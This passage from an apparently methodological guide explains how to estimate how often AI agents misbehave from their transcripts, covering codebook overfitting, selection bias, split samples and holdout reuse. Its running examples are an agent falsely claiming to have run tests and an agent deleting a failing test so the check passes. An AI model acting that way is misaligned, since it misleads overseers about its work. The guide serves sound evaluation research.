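The right figure depends on what she is measuring and what counts as a claim to have run tests. 6% is too high as an estimate of how often her written rule applies. But if all 30 phrasings are claims to have run tests, 6% is the true prevalence of the behaviour, and the new count is too low because her rule has no clauses for the 20 phrasings she hasn't seen yet. If "everything works as expected now" isn't a claim about tests at all, the original 3% is right and both other figures are too high. Testing on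 new episodes removes the advantage the clauses had on the old ones, but it doesn't settle which phrasings should count as claims.

Testing a codebook on the episodes used to build it also inflates accuracy and agreement. Suppose that in 100 episodes 80 are plain and 20 are borderline, and that without a specific clause a coder gets borderline cases right half the time. The evaluator adds clauses until the coder gets all 20 right, so the measured accuracy is 100%. In the next 100 episodes, her clauses might settle only eight of the 20 borderline cases. The coder guesses at the other twelve and gets six wrong, so accuracy falls to 94%. If the behaviour has a prevalence of 5%, those six errors outnumber the five true cases. An evaluator who relied on the 100% figure would not adjust her count for these errors.

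Two human coders who argued over those 20 episodes will also agree about them next time, partly because they remember the argument.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes the extreme case. With 100 data points and 100 measurements of each, a flat boundary can always separate two groups perfectly, even if both groups came from the same distribution. Nobody writes a codebook that flexible, because people have to be able to understand the clauses, but a codebook with a clause for every awkward transcript comes closer to that flexibility than its author may realise.

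To check their categories, Pitre and colleagues had three annotators each read 200 failed debates and describe what went wrong before seeing the categories. The detailed labels covered 93.4% of the errors the annotators described. The automatic labels also matched the annotators' agreed labels well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This is good evidence that the categories describe the debates they came from. But the 200 debates were apparently part of the same collection, so the match may be somewhat worse on new ones. Pitre and colleagues did test their program on debates left out of its training, but for a different task, predicting errors in the next round of a debate.

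### Reading mostly the failures

People who want to know why an agent fails naturally read the episodes in which it failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) derives its ten agent failure modes from failed runs and earlier lists. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has a judge assign failure categories only to runs that missed the task's success criterion. This is a sensible way to describe failures, but it is misleading to quote the result as a rate for all the agent's runs.

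In another run of the coding evaluation, the agent fails in 100 of its 400 episodes. The evaluator reads 60 of the failures and finds that in 30 of them (50%), the agent claims to have run tests that it did not run. If those 60 are typical, about 50 of the 100 failures show this behaviour. If no successful episodes show it, its prevalence across all episodes is about 50 out of 400, or 12.5%.

She has not read any successes, though, so she does not know that they never show it. The prevalence over all episodes is

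(share that fail × rate among failures) + (share that succeed × rate among successes),

or 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × s, where s is the unknown rate among successes. If s is 10%, the prevalence is 20%. If the agent claims phantom tests just as often when its code happens to work, the prevalence really is 50%.

Reading 60 failures from a new run would give her about 50% again, so testing on new episodes won't reveal this error if those episodes are also failures. She has to read some successes as well, or report the number as a share of failures.

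Pitre and colleagues did look at successes. They labelled 500 debates that had reached the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Some errors were much more common in failed debates and others were equally common in both. Across all their experiments, 3,543 of 7,300 attempts (49%) ended in a wrong answer, which allows a rough estimate of the rates over all debates:

| Error | Failed debates | Successful debates | All debates, roughly |
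|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% | 33% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% | 45% |
| Failure to recover from a mistake | 94% | 37% | 65% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% | 35% |

(The last column is only an illustration. The comparison with successes left out the coding tasks and debates that ended after one round, while the 49% covers everything.)

Someone who read only the failed debates would have estimated the rate of reasoning errors correctly but put persistent wrong framing at nearly twice its actual rate. They could not have told from those debates alone which estimate was accurate.

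Part of the gap between the groups may come from the labelling. The judge labelled the successful debates without knowing how they had ended, but the categories for the failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong. A judge who knows that a debate failed has a reason to look for a wrong framing. If the comparison reused the labels from the failed debates, the true difference between failures and successes could be smaller than the measured one.

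### When the codebook depends on who got which treatment

Evaluators often want to compare two percentages. Ours might test whether the agent claims more tests when the system prompt asks for confident reports. If she writes the codebook from the same episodes, she has a further problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes it for experiments whose outcomes are texts. A revised version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2022.

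They treat the codebook as a function, g, that turns a text into a set of categories. Let Yᵢ(1) be what person i would write under the treatment and Yᵢ(0) what the same person would write without it. The effect of the treatment on category k is then the average of

g(Yᵢ(1))ₖ − g(Yᵢ(0))ₖ

over everyone. An ordinary experiment assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment the others received. This is plausible if people answer separately, and if g is fixed.

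But researchers usually learn g by reading a set of documents, J, from which they write a codebook, g_J. The contents of J depend on who received the treatment, so g_J does too. If person 4 had been in the other group, the researchers might have written a different codebook and given person 1's unchanged answer a different label. The researchers created this link by writing one codebook from all the answers, even though the participants never influenced each other. Egami and colleagues first called this an "analyst induced" violation of the ordinary assumption, and in the later version "the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with Latent Variables".

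Their example has four people, two of whom receive the treatment:

| | Writes about, if treated | Writes about, if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | The candidate's morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Political polarization | Immigration |

There are six ways to choose the two treated people. If the treatment goes to persons 1 and 2, the researchers see only morals and immigration, and they write a codebook with two categories. If it goes to persons 3 and 4, they see only taxes and polarization. In the other four cases they see all four topics. Egami and colleagues argue that because the categories change from one random assignment to the next, researchers cannot compare the estimates, and cannot even define the method's bias without further assumptions.

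This table connects their argument with the selection of frequent categories. The treatment's true effect is to raise the share of people who write about morals by 50 percentage points, because it would move persons 1 and 2 from taxes to morals and would not change whether the other two write about morals. With a codebook fixed in advance, the six possible experiments give estimates of 100, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 0 points, which average 50. But nobody writes about morals in the experiment that gives 0, so researchers who learn their categories from the answers never create that category or report the 0. The other five estimates average 60 points.

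Their other concern is overfitting, which here means choosing a codebook that fits accidents of the sample. Suppose our evaluator runs 200 episodes under each system prompt and finds six clear cases of claimed tests under each. Five borderline phrases also occur, in these numbers of episodes:

| Phrase | Confident prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
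| E | 2 | 2 |

If she counts all five, the totals are both 14. The confident prompt leads by 11 to 7 if she counts only A and B, and trails by 7 to 11 if she counts only C and D. Neither difference is statistically significant, but five phrases already allow 32 codebooks, and a real evaluation has many more. Egami and colleagues point out that this is easier with text than with other data, because people are good at justifying a category after the fact. They therefore doubt that checking the categories against the texts is enough protection.

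They had trouble with fitted labels in their own experiment on how people would punish someone who had entered the United States illegally. They wrote topic labels using half of the answers, then opened the other half and found that some labels were inaccurate. They had tried to sort the topics under prison, deportation and permission to stay, but the new answers needed more categories. Relabelling at that point would have defeated the purpose of holding answers back, so they ran the experiment again with 1,094 respondents.

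The dependence disappears if the researchers fix g before they open the documents used for the estimate, which they can do by splitting the sample. It does no harm if every possible assignment would have led to the same codebook, so Egami and colleagues say that research without a split is not automatically invalid.

### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have measured the effect of selecting and estimating from the same data. A brain scan divides the brain into about 100,000 small cubes called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to what they are studying, then use the same scan to report how strongly those voxels respond. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this circular analysis, or "double dipping".

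Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked every study using functional magnetic resonance imaging that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 didn't include enough information to tell. A paper's main claim may not rest on its circular analysis, and the distortion is sometimes small, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

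To see how large it could be, they used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They tested whether a program could tell from the brain activity which judgment a person was making. They used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions, then divided the data into a training half and a test half. The program identified both the type of object and the type of judgment with more than 90% accuracy. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the program did just as well.

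They then chose the voxels without using the test half. With random numbers, accuracy fell to the 50% expected from guessing. With the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgment also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The judgment finding was therefore an artefact, while the object finding was real but exaggerated. The original analysis could not show this difference because, although it had separate training and test data, the split came after the voxels had been chosen. An evaluator makes the same mistake if she reads all 400 transcripts, writes her codebook and then sets half of them aside for testing.

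A second demonstration is closer to the stretched definitions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting properly for the number of voxels searched. Then they tested whether it responded more to A than to B. Although the true responses to A and B were equal, the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

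The search found a real region. The error came from its edges, where a voxel was more likely to be included if noise had raised its response to A. Borderline transcripts can similarly inflate the measured prevalence of claimed tests, even if the behaviour is real.

Dividing data into groups after looking at it can also make chance variation look like an effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes a researcher who finds no overall change in the firing rates of some neurons. She then groups the neurons by their initial firing rate and finds that the rate rose in the least active ones. Some of these were probably firing unusually slowly when first measured, and their rates would have risen anyway. An evaluator who selects the tasks on which an agent scored worst and reruns them will see the same kind of apparent improvement.

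The problem continued after the 2008 papers. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. His estimate covers a somewhat different error, in which researchers fail to test a new idea against what the field already knows and so present old knowledge as a discovery, so it should not be added to the earlier count.

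### Differences between groups found in the same data

Some tools sort transcripts without a written codebook. A clustering algorithm groups similar transcripts, and the evaluator looks at each group and names it. The evaluator may then be tempted to test whether the groups differ.

Groups made by splitting episodes on a measurement will nearly always differ significantly on that measurement. Suppose the lengths of 100 episodes follow a single bell curve on a suitable scale, and we divide the episodes into a longer half and a shorter half. A standard test of whether the halves differ in average length gives a t-statistic of about 13, where 2 is enough for significance. The test will report a difference in practically every sample, even though there is only one kind of episode. Clustering algorithms also split episodes this way, but use more measurements at once.

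Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, call the resulting rate of false alarms "extremely inflated" and show this in simulated data with no real groups. They also clustered 600 blood cells, all memory T cells, and the algorithm divided them into groups of 64, 428 and 108. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for each pair of groups. Their own test, which accounts for the fact that the algorithm chose the groups, gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they used 200 cells of each of three different types, both tests gave very strong evidence that the groups differed.

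Their correction can miss real differences between groups. In a set of penguin measurements, it gave large p-values for some pairs of groups that contained different species and looked clearly separate.

In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes each, drawing every count from the same distribution. When they used an algorithm to split the cells into two groups, all five genes appeared to differ between the groups.

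New data do not solve this problem, as both papers explain and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) confirms for another popular algorithm. A researcher can find the groups in one half of the cells and test the other half, but she has to assign the new cells to groups using their gene activity, which is also what she tests. Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the counts within each cell, using one part to determine the group and the other for the test. This relies on an assumption about how the counts vary.

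Whether fresh transcripts help depends on the question. If a judge labels episodes as "struggling" because the agent repeats commands, those episodes will contain more commands than the others in any fresh sample, so a test of that difference is worthless. But the evaluator can use fresh episodes to measure how common "struggling" is, and whether it is more common under one of two randomly assigned system prompts, provided that the judge does not see the prompt. Neither question compares "struggling" episodes with the others on the behavior used to label them.

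### How large the bias is for agents, and when it reverses

No published study appears to have measured this inflation directly on agent transcripts by writing a codebook on one set of episodes and comparing its count there with its count on a second set. Pitre and colleagues report frequencies only for the debates that shaped their categories and for the comparison group of successes. The arithmetic above shows what can happen under stated assumptions, and the brain scans show that it does happen to careful researchers, but neither gives a typical figure for agents.

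The bias should be small for very common behaviours. If one habit appears in 30% of episodes and nineteen others each appear in 5%, the first will be the most frequent in practically every sample of 100, so luck plays no part in choosing it and its expected count is 30. Borderline cases also matter less. Adding 12 doubtful episodes to 12 clear ones doubles the prevalence, but adding them to 300 clear ones out of 400 raises it from 75% to 78%.

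A larger sample reduces the inflation from both luck and fitting. With 4,000 transcripts instead of 400, the evaluator would see 29 or all 30 of the agent's borderline phrasings, and her clauses would match nearly as many new episodes as old ones. A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from reading only failures, because 600 failures represent the successful episodes no better than 60 do.

A category taken from theory or an earlier evaluation does not have the selection problem, because the evaluator would have counted it however often it appeared. Refusals in the coding example are one such category.

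Building and testing a codebook on the same episodes can also make prevalence look too low. A codebook has no entry for a behaviour that nobody saw, which in effect gives that behaviour a prevalence of zero. An agent that does something disastrous in one episode in a thousand will probably not do it in any of 400 episodes. Luck can also mislead an evaluator who is looking for reassurance. Among the 20 habits that each truly appear in 5% of episodes, the one she sees least often will show up in only about 1.4% of her 100 transcripts. If she picks it out afterwards to report that the agent "hardly ever" does this, her figure will be far too low.

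An evaluator who reads only failed episodes can underestimate the prevalence of a behaviour that leads to success. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test may pass the task's automatic check, so the episode counts as a success. If the agent does this in 20% of the 300 successful episodes and 5% of the 100 failures, the overall prevalence is about 16%, but the evaluator will report 5%.

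## How should episodes be divided between discovery and confirmation?

Holding episodes back only helps if the evaluator divides them before reading any. She can then search one part freely and count claimed tests in the other. She also has to decide which episodes to hold back and how many, and a poor choice can undo the benefit.

### The split-sample procedure

The procedure that Egami and colleagues recommend needs little change for transcripts. Before any other work, even routine cleaning of the text, researchers randomly divide the documents into a training set (the discovery episodes) and a test set (the confirmation episodes). A survey firm or another third party can hold the test set, so that readers don't have to take the researchers' word that they didn't look at it early.

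Only the test set has to represent the population that the final number applies to, so researchers may add other documents to the training set if these help them write better categories. For example, our evaluator could read transcripts from an older version of the agent alongside her discovery episodes.

Researchers may analyze the training set however they like. They try out, merge and discard categories until they have a codebook that people can interpret and apply, and that measures something the researchers care about. They also check the codebook on the training set, by reading the documents under each label and asking whether the label would surprise a reader.

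Before opening the test set, researchers review the labels one last time. They finalize the labels and example documents and write down the analysis, including any correction for the number of tests. Then they apply the codebook to the test set once, compute the estimate, and check whether the labels fit the new documents. If the fit is poor, they can report it and plan another study, but they cannot change the codebook.

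Because of that rule, Egami and colleagues had to repeat their immigration experiment when some topic labels proved wrong. About eight weeks later, they ran it on people who had not taken part before. This time two team members independently labelled the topics using only the training half, and agreed on a final set before opening the rest. The main result was similar in all three versions they reported: people who read that the immigrant had a criminal past wrote more about severe punishment and deportation. The wrong labels had not led to a false conclusion, but the researchers needed new answers to find that out.

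Their default is to put half of the documents in each set. For a second study they used a very different division. They had 113,424 complaints that consumers had sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and wanted to know which features of a complaint led to a prompt response from the company. They put 10% in the training set and 90% in the test set, because 11,000 complaints gave them plenty of material for finding features and a larger test set would give more precise estimates. An algorithm proposed features from the training set, and they refitted it many times before settling on eight. In the test set, detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints about debt collectors were less likely to. (Nobody had assigned the complaints at random, so these associations may have other causes.)

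Machine learning researchers often rotate the parts of a dataset so that each serves once as the test set, which avoids wasting data. Egami and colleagues explain that this does not work when people write the codebook, because a person who has read the first part cannot forget it when she moves to the second. Each rotation may also produce different categories, which leaves no single quantity to average. A language model that writes codebooks could start each rotation with no memory of the last, but its categories might still differ.

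How the episodes are split also affects which categories the evaluator writes. Egami and colleagues accept this and reply that all research depends on the order in which people see the evidence. Splitting makes the estimate for a chosen category trustworthy, but other categories may still be worth measuring.

### Why attempts at one task belong together

The evaluator should hold back all ten attempts at 20 of her 40 tasks, rather than five attempts at every task. Either way, she has 200 episodes for discovery and 200 for confirmation.

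Attempts at one task share the same code, the same instructions and often the same obstacle. Suppose that on one task the test runner is missing, and the agent writes "I verified the fix" in eight of its ten attempts. If the evaluator splits each task's attempts evenly between discovery and confirmation, she will see the phrase in about four discovery episodes, write a clause for it, and then find it in about four confirmation episodes. Her clause will seem to work on unseen episodes, but she has only learned that the agent reacts the same way to the same obstacle.

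Splitting episodes by attempt can badly distort a prevalence estimate. Suppose there are 20 bad habits, and each depends entirely on the task. Each task has a 5% chance of triggering a given habit, and a task that triggers it does so in every attempt. Among 40 tasks, the most frequent habit will appear on 4.9 on average, or about 12%. If the evaluator holds back half of the attempts at each task, she will find that habit in about 12% of both the discovery and confirmation episodes, more than twice the true rate, and the agreement will make her more confident. If she instead holds back half of the tasks, she should expect to find that habit in 5% of the held-back half, whatever she found in the other. Real habits depend partly on the task and partly on chance, so splitting by attempt would usually remove some of the inflation but not all.

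Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, follow the same rule for survey data that come in clusters, such as villages. They assign each whole cluster to one of the two samples, so that the samples are independent.

In general, the evaluator should keep episodes that share an environment together, even when they come from different tasks. For example, if the 40 tasks come from eight code repositories, all the tasks in one repository may lack a test runner, so she should assign each whole repository either to discovery or to confirmation, even if this leaves only four repositories for confirmation.

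She can still balance the two sets by language. Twenty of her tasks are in Python and twenty are in JavaScript, so she can draw ten of each at random for discovery and leave the rest for confirmation. Egami and colleagues recommend stratifying this way on any characteristic that matters to the analysis.

### How many episodes to read

The discovery episodes need to be numerous enough for the evaluator to meet the behaviours she would want to know about. If a behaviour appears in a share p of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes is

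1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 5% of episodes, an evaluator needs 59 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one case. She needs 299 episodes if the prevalence is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the prevalence gives a good approximation of the number needed.

Repeated attempts at one task are less useful for discovery than attempts at different tasks. If a habit depends entirely on the task, as in the example above, her 20 discovery tasks give her only a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of seeing it, however many attempts she reads. She would need 59 tasks for a 95% chance. If the habit instead appeared at random in 5% of episodes on every task, her 200 discovery episodes would almost certainly include a case.

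Pitre and colleagues checked how quickly their own categories appeared as they sampled more of their 3,211 failed debates. They drew ten random samples at most sizes and counted how many of the categories turned up in each:

| Failed debates sampled | Share of the 26 finest labels that appeared |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

All the broad categories appeared in samples of 50. The formula explains why the last few labels took so long to appear. Agents misread a tool's output in only 14 of the 3,211 debates, so a sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including such a case, and a sample of 500 has about a 90% chance.

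These figures are an optimistic guide to discovery. A label counted as recovered if at least one debate in the sample carried it, but Pitre and colleagues had already built the list of labels from all 3,211 debates. Someone who reads 50 debates without the list might see an agent misread a tool's output and dismiss it as unimportant, or might want several cases before writing a definition. Failed debates also contain many errors, and most of them carried several labels. Fifty ordinary coding episodes, most of them successful, would probably reveal less.

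Even so, the study suggests stopping early if the aim is a short list of common problems. The evaluator will probably see most of the broad categories she is going to find in her first 50 or so transcripts, if they come from as many different tasks as possible. She would do better to search deliberately for rare and serious behaviours than to rely on reading enough episodes to come across them.

### How many to hold back

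For confirmation, the evaluator has to decide how precise the final estimate should be. With n independent episodes, a 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side of the estimate. If claimed tests have a prevalence of 10%, 200 independent episodes give a margin of about 4 percentage points.

However, her 200 confirmation episodes come from only 20 tasks, so she has to divide 200 by the design effect, the same correction she used for refusals. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per task and r is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. She used r = 0.2 for refusals, but claimed tests may depend more on the task. If r is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6. The 200 episodes then give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the margin grows from about 4 points to about 9.

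More attempts at the same tasks barely help:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Episodes | Equivalent independent episodes | Margin around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 43 | 8.9 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 49 | 8.4 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 77 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 143 | 4.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.2 points |

With a correlation of 0.4, 20 tasks can never be worth more than 20/0.4 = 50 independent episodes. (The formula is also slightly generous when there are so few tasks, so the true margin in the first row is nearer 9.5 points.)

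To plan a study, she can start with the margin she wants and calculate how many episodes she needs. A margin of 5 points around 10% takes about 139 independent episodes. With ten attempts per task, she would need 64 tasks and 640 episodes, but with two attempts per task, she would need 97 tasks and only 194 episodes. Unless writing a new task costs far more than running the agent, she should hold back many tasks with few attempts per task. She can estimate r from the discovery episodes, although with 20 tasks the estimate will be rough.

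Sources differ on what share of episodes to use for discovery. In simulations, Fafchamps and Labonne found that an even split detected real effects more often than 30/70 or 70/30 at every sample size they tried. Their design needs a large first part, though, because the researcher carries a hypothesis forward only if it is statistically significant there, whereas a person reading transcripts can get an idea from three examples.

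*Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) argues that the planning sample only has to be big enough to produce a sensible plan, so its share can shrink as the data grow. It cites a study that used 10% of its data, about 13,800 matched pairs of people, for planning, and the better analysis of the other 90% more than made up for the smaller sample. An evaluator with 2,000 tasks could likewise read a tenth of them and hold back the rest. With 40 tasks, a tenth is only four, so she probably needs the even split.

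### What a split costs, and the replies

If the evaluator had fixed her rule for claimed tests before the first run, she could have counted cases in all 40 tasks, with a margin of about 6 points instead of 9. Egami and colleagues call this loss of efficiency the biggest concern about their procedure. They add that the loss is hard to predict because researchers have to choose the size of the test set before they know what they will measure in it.

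Fafchamps and Labonne reply that this comparison assumes the researcher would have thought of the right question in advance. They imagine a treatment that affects only one of 100 possible outcomes. A researcher with a pre-analysis plan names ten outcomes and tests them on all N observations, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The affected outcome is among her ten with probability ψ. A researcher with a split sample tests all 100 outcomes in the first half and usually finds about five false alarms and the real effect. She then tests only these significant outcomes in the second half.

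If the real effect is δ standard deviations, the chances of detecting it are

- with a plan: ψ × Φ(δ√(N/4) − z₁₀)
- with an even split: Φ(δ√(N/8) − z₁) × Φ(δ√(N/8) − z_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, B is the number of outcomes carried forward, and z with a subscript is the cut-off after correcting for that number of tests. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, 3,000 observations and six outcomes carried forward, the split detects the effect about 87% of the time. The plan detects it almost every time if it is on the list and never otherwise, so the plan is better only if the researcher had at least an 87% chance of listing it.

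The less the researcher knows beforehand, the smaller the sample at which splitting becomes the better choice. For the same effect, Fafchamps and Labonne put this crossover at about 2,300 observations if ψ is 0.75, 1,500 if it is 0.5, and 700 if it is 0.25. The case of little prior knowledge fits claimed tests quite well, since the evaluator had not thought of them before she started reading.

But the simulated samples are much larger than hers. For a behaviour with a prevalence of 10%, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a difference of 6 percentage points, and her 400 episodes carry only about as much information as 87 independent ones. Clustering also raised the required sample size in the simulations. With 20 observations per cluster, the split needed about 5,000 observations for an 80% chance of detection at a within-cluster correlation of 0.05, and about 8,000 at 0.1. Fafchamps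 and Labonne advise against splitting when treatments are expensive and samples therefore small. An evaluator with 40 tasks can use a split to find out whether claimed tests are common or rare, but not to reliably detect a difference of a few percentage points between two prompts.

Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, find that their improved version of the split, despite giving up half the data, yields 90% as many discoveries as the best possible pre-analysis plan when all the hypotheses are equally plausible and interesting. When some hypotheses matter more or are more likely to be true, they recommend a hybrid in which the researcher names those in advance and explores the rest with a split. This hybrid can detect more than any pre-analysis plan alone. They applied it to an earlier study of a community development programme and found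 that it would have led to qualitatively different conclusions.

The hybrid suits the coding evaluation. The evaluator fixed the refusal question in advance, so she can answer it with all 400 episodes, but she can check claimed tests only on the 200 held back. Somebody still has to label refusals in the held-back transcripts. If she reads them herself, she will notice other things, and the transcripts will no longer be useful for confirmation. A colleague or a judge can label them instead and give her only the refusal counts.

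Splitting can even increase the chance of detecting an effect when the alternative is to test every outcome. *Planning for gold* (2024) simulates observational studies with many outcomes, where a result must also hold up under substantial possible bias. Choosing outcomes with a 20% planning sample and testing them on the rest gave an average power of about 0.24, compared with about 0.16 for testing every outcome on the full data with a Bonferroni correction. Both are low, but testing fewer outcomes raised power by more than giving up a fifth of the data reduced it.

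*Inferactive data analysis* (2017) describes tests that can be considerably more powerful than a plain split because they keep some of the information in the exploratory data and correct for the way the researcher used it. They require an exact mathematical description of how the results of the search led to the hypothesis. A researcher can write that description for an algorithm that picks the largest of 100 differences, but not for an evaluator who read 200 transcripts and became suspicious of the phrase "I verified the fix".

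### Running the agent again

*Inferactive data analysis* calls collecting more data the simplest way to confirm an exploratory finding, and evaluators can do this more easily than most researchers. Our evaluator has already read all 400 transcripts, so collecting new ones is her only way to confirm a finding. Collecting new episodes also helps an evaluator who could still split the existing ones, because she can use all of them for discovery and choose the size of the new sample after learning how common the behaviour seems and how strongly it depends on the task.

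An advantage of held-back episodes over new ones is that they come from the same run as the discovery episodes. If she runs the agent again a month later, the provider may have changed the model, and she may mistake the effect of that change for a correction of her first estimate. If she does collect new episodes, she should fix their number in advance, as she did for refusals.

What she can claim depends on what is new:

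| New episodes | What she can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same tasks | How often the agent claims tests on these tasks | Whether the tasks are typical |
| Same agent, new tasks | How often it does so on tasks of this kind | Whether other agents do it |
| Different model | Whether the behaviour occurs beyond the first model | How common it is in the first agent |

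New attempts at the same tasks can give a narrow interval. If she wants to know only about her 20 confirmation tasks, differences between tasks no longer add sampling error, and the margin around 10% becomes 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n), or about 3 points with 200 episodes and a correlation of 0.4. This design suits a company that cares about a fixed list of jobs. But if she noticed the behaviour on those tasks because they provoke it, they will provoke it again, so she needs new tasks to estimate how often the agent claims phantom tests in general.

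New tasks have to come from the same source as the old ones, or at least from a source the researcher can describe. If she writes them after reading the transcripts, she may choose tasks where she expects the agent to cheat, which would make the new prevalence estimate too high. Drawing more tasks at random from the original pool avoids this.

Episodes from a different model can be used to check a labelling procedure, as in Thomas and colleagues' protocol, but they are a poor check on a prevalence estimate. If claimed tests fall from 6% of episodes with the first model to 2% with its successor, the first figure may have been inflated, or the developer may have fixed the problem. If the rate stays near 6%, there is good reason to think that the behaviour is not specific to one release.

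### Using the confirmation episodes more than once

Egami and colleagues say the most important rule is to use the test set only once. This is hard to do when the evaluator finds, in her confirmation episodes, that the judge counts crashed test runs as phantom ones, because she will want to correct the codebook clause and count again. If she does, the corrected codebook has been fitted partly to those episodes, and the second count has some of the same problems as a count in the discovery episodes.

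One correction may bias the result only slightly, but the bias grows with repeated choices. Suppose she tries ten versions of the judge's prompt, each of which labels 90% of transcripts correctly, and scores them all on the same 100 confirmation transcripts. If the versions make mistakes independently, the best one will score about 94% on average, and by reporting that score she will overstate the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points.

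In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to ask many questions of the same held-out data. The researcher never sees that data. She sends each question to a program, which computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two answers are close, the program returns the training answer, so she learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. The noise hides the quirks of individual cases, so she cannot gradually fit her analysis to them. After a limited number of such disagreements, she needs new data.

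"The reusable holdout" tests its method, which adds noise to held-out results, on random data in which no variable predicts the outcome. When a researcher reused an ordinary held-out set to choose variables, the resulting classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate, though its true accuracy was 50%. With the paper's method, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%. But the simulation had 10,000 cases in each set. An evaluator whose 20 tasks already give her a 9-point margin of error has little room for more noise, so for small agent evaluations the idea is more useful as an explanation of what goes wrong than as a tool.

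The best-known evidence on how much reusing a test set matters is reassuring. For years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original instructions as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and gains on the old photographs corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their classifiers to quirks of the old test set, the recent gains should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new photographs being slightly harder.

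The harm may be small partly because classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. The ten judge prompts would also share many mistakes, so the best of them would score less than 94%. Researchers choosing among similar systems have fewer independent chances to get lucky than they have systems.

This is only partly comforting for someone measuring a prevalence. She cares about the level as well as the order, and the level moved by more than ten points between two test sets that were meant to be equivalent. Reuse apparently did not cause the shift, but her confirmation tasks could differ from another reasonable set of tasks in the same way, and opening them only once would not prevent that.

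Language models brought a more direct problem, because developers train them on internet text that may include the test questions and answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some models had partly memorised those questions.

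Developers can also gain from choosing among many versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Each variant collected its own votes, so nobody reused a fixed test set. But a developer who publishes only the best of many scores will still overstate that model's quality, for the same reason as the evaluator with ten prompts.

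The ImageNet result does not justify reusing confirmation episodes freely, because it concerns rankings of similar systems on tens of thousands of photographs. An evaluator has a few dozen tasks and may be adjusting her definition directly to fit them. Once she has changed the codebook in response to the confirmation episodes, it is safest to treat them as discovery episodes and find new ones for confirmation.

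If new tasks will be hard to get, she can reserve some for a second attempt at confirmation. She could use 20 of her 40 tasks for discovery and seal the rest in two sets of ten, opening the second set only if the first exposes a fault in the codebook. With a correlation of 0.4 between episodes of the same task, each set would be equivalent to about 22 independent episodes. Her margin of error around a rate of 10% would be nearly 13 points, instead of 9 with all 20 tasks in one set.

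## How is a codebook frozen, checked and applied?

Before opening any confirmation episodes, the evaluator has to turn her notes on claimed tests into a codebook that a colleague or a judge could apply without asking her questions. She then freezes it, checks whether other people apply it as she intended, and counts the cases. The resulting percentage alone won't show whether she made a mistake in any of these steps.

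### What a freeze has to cover

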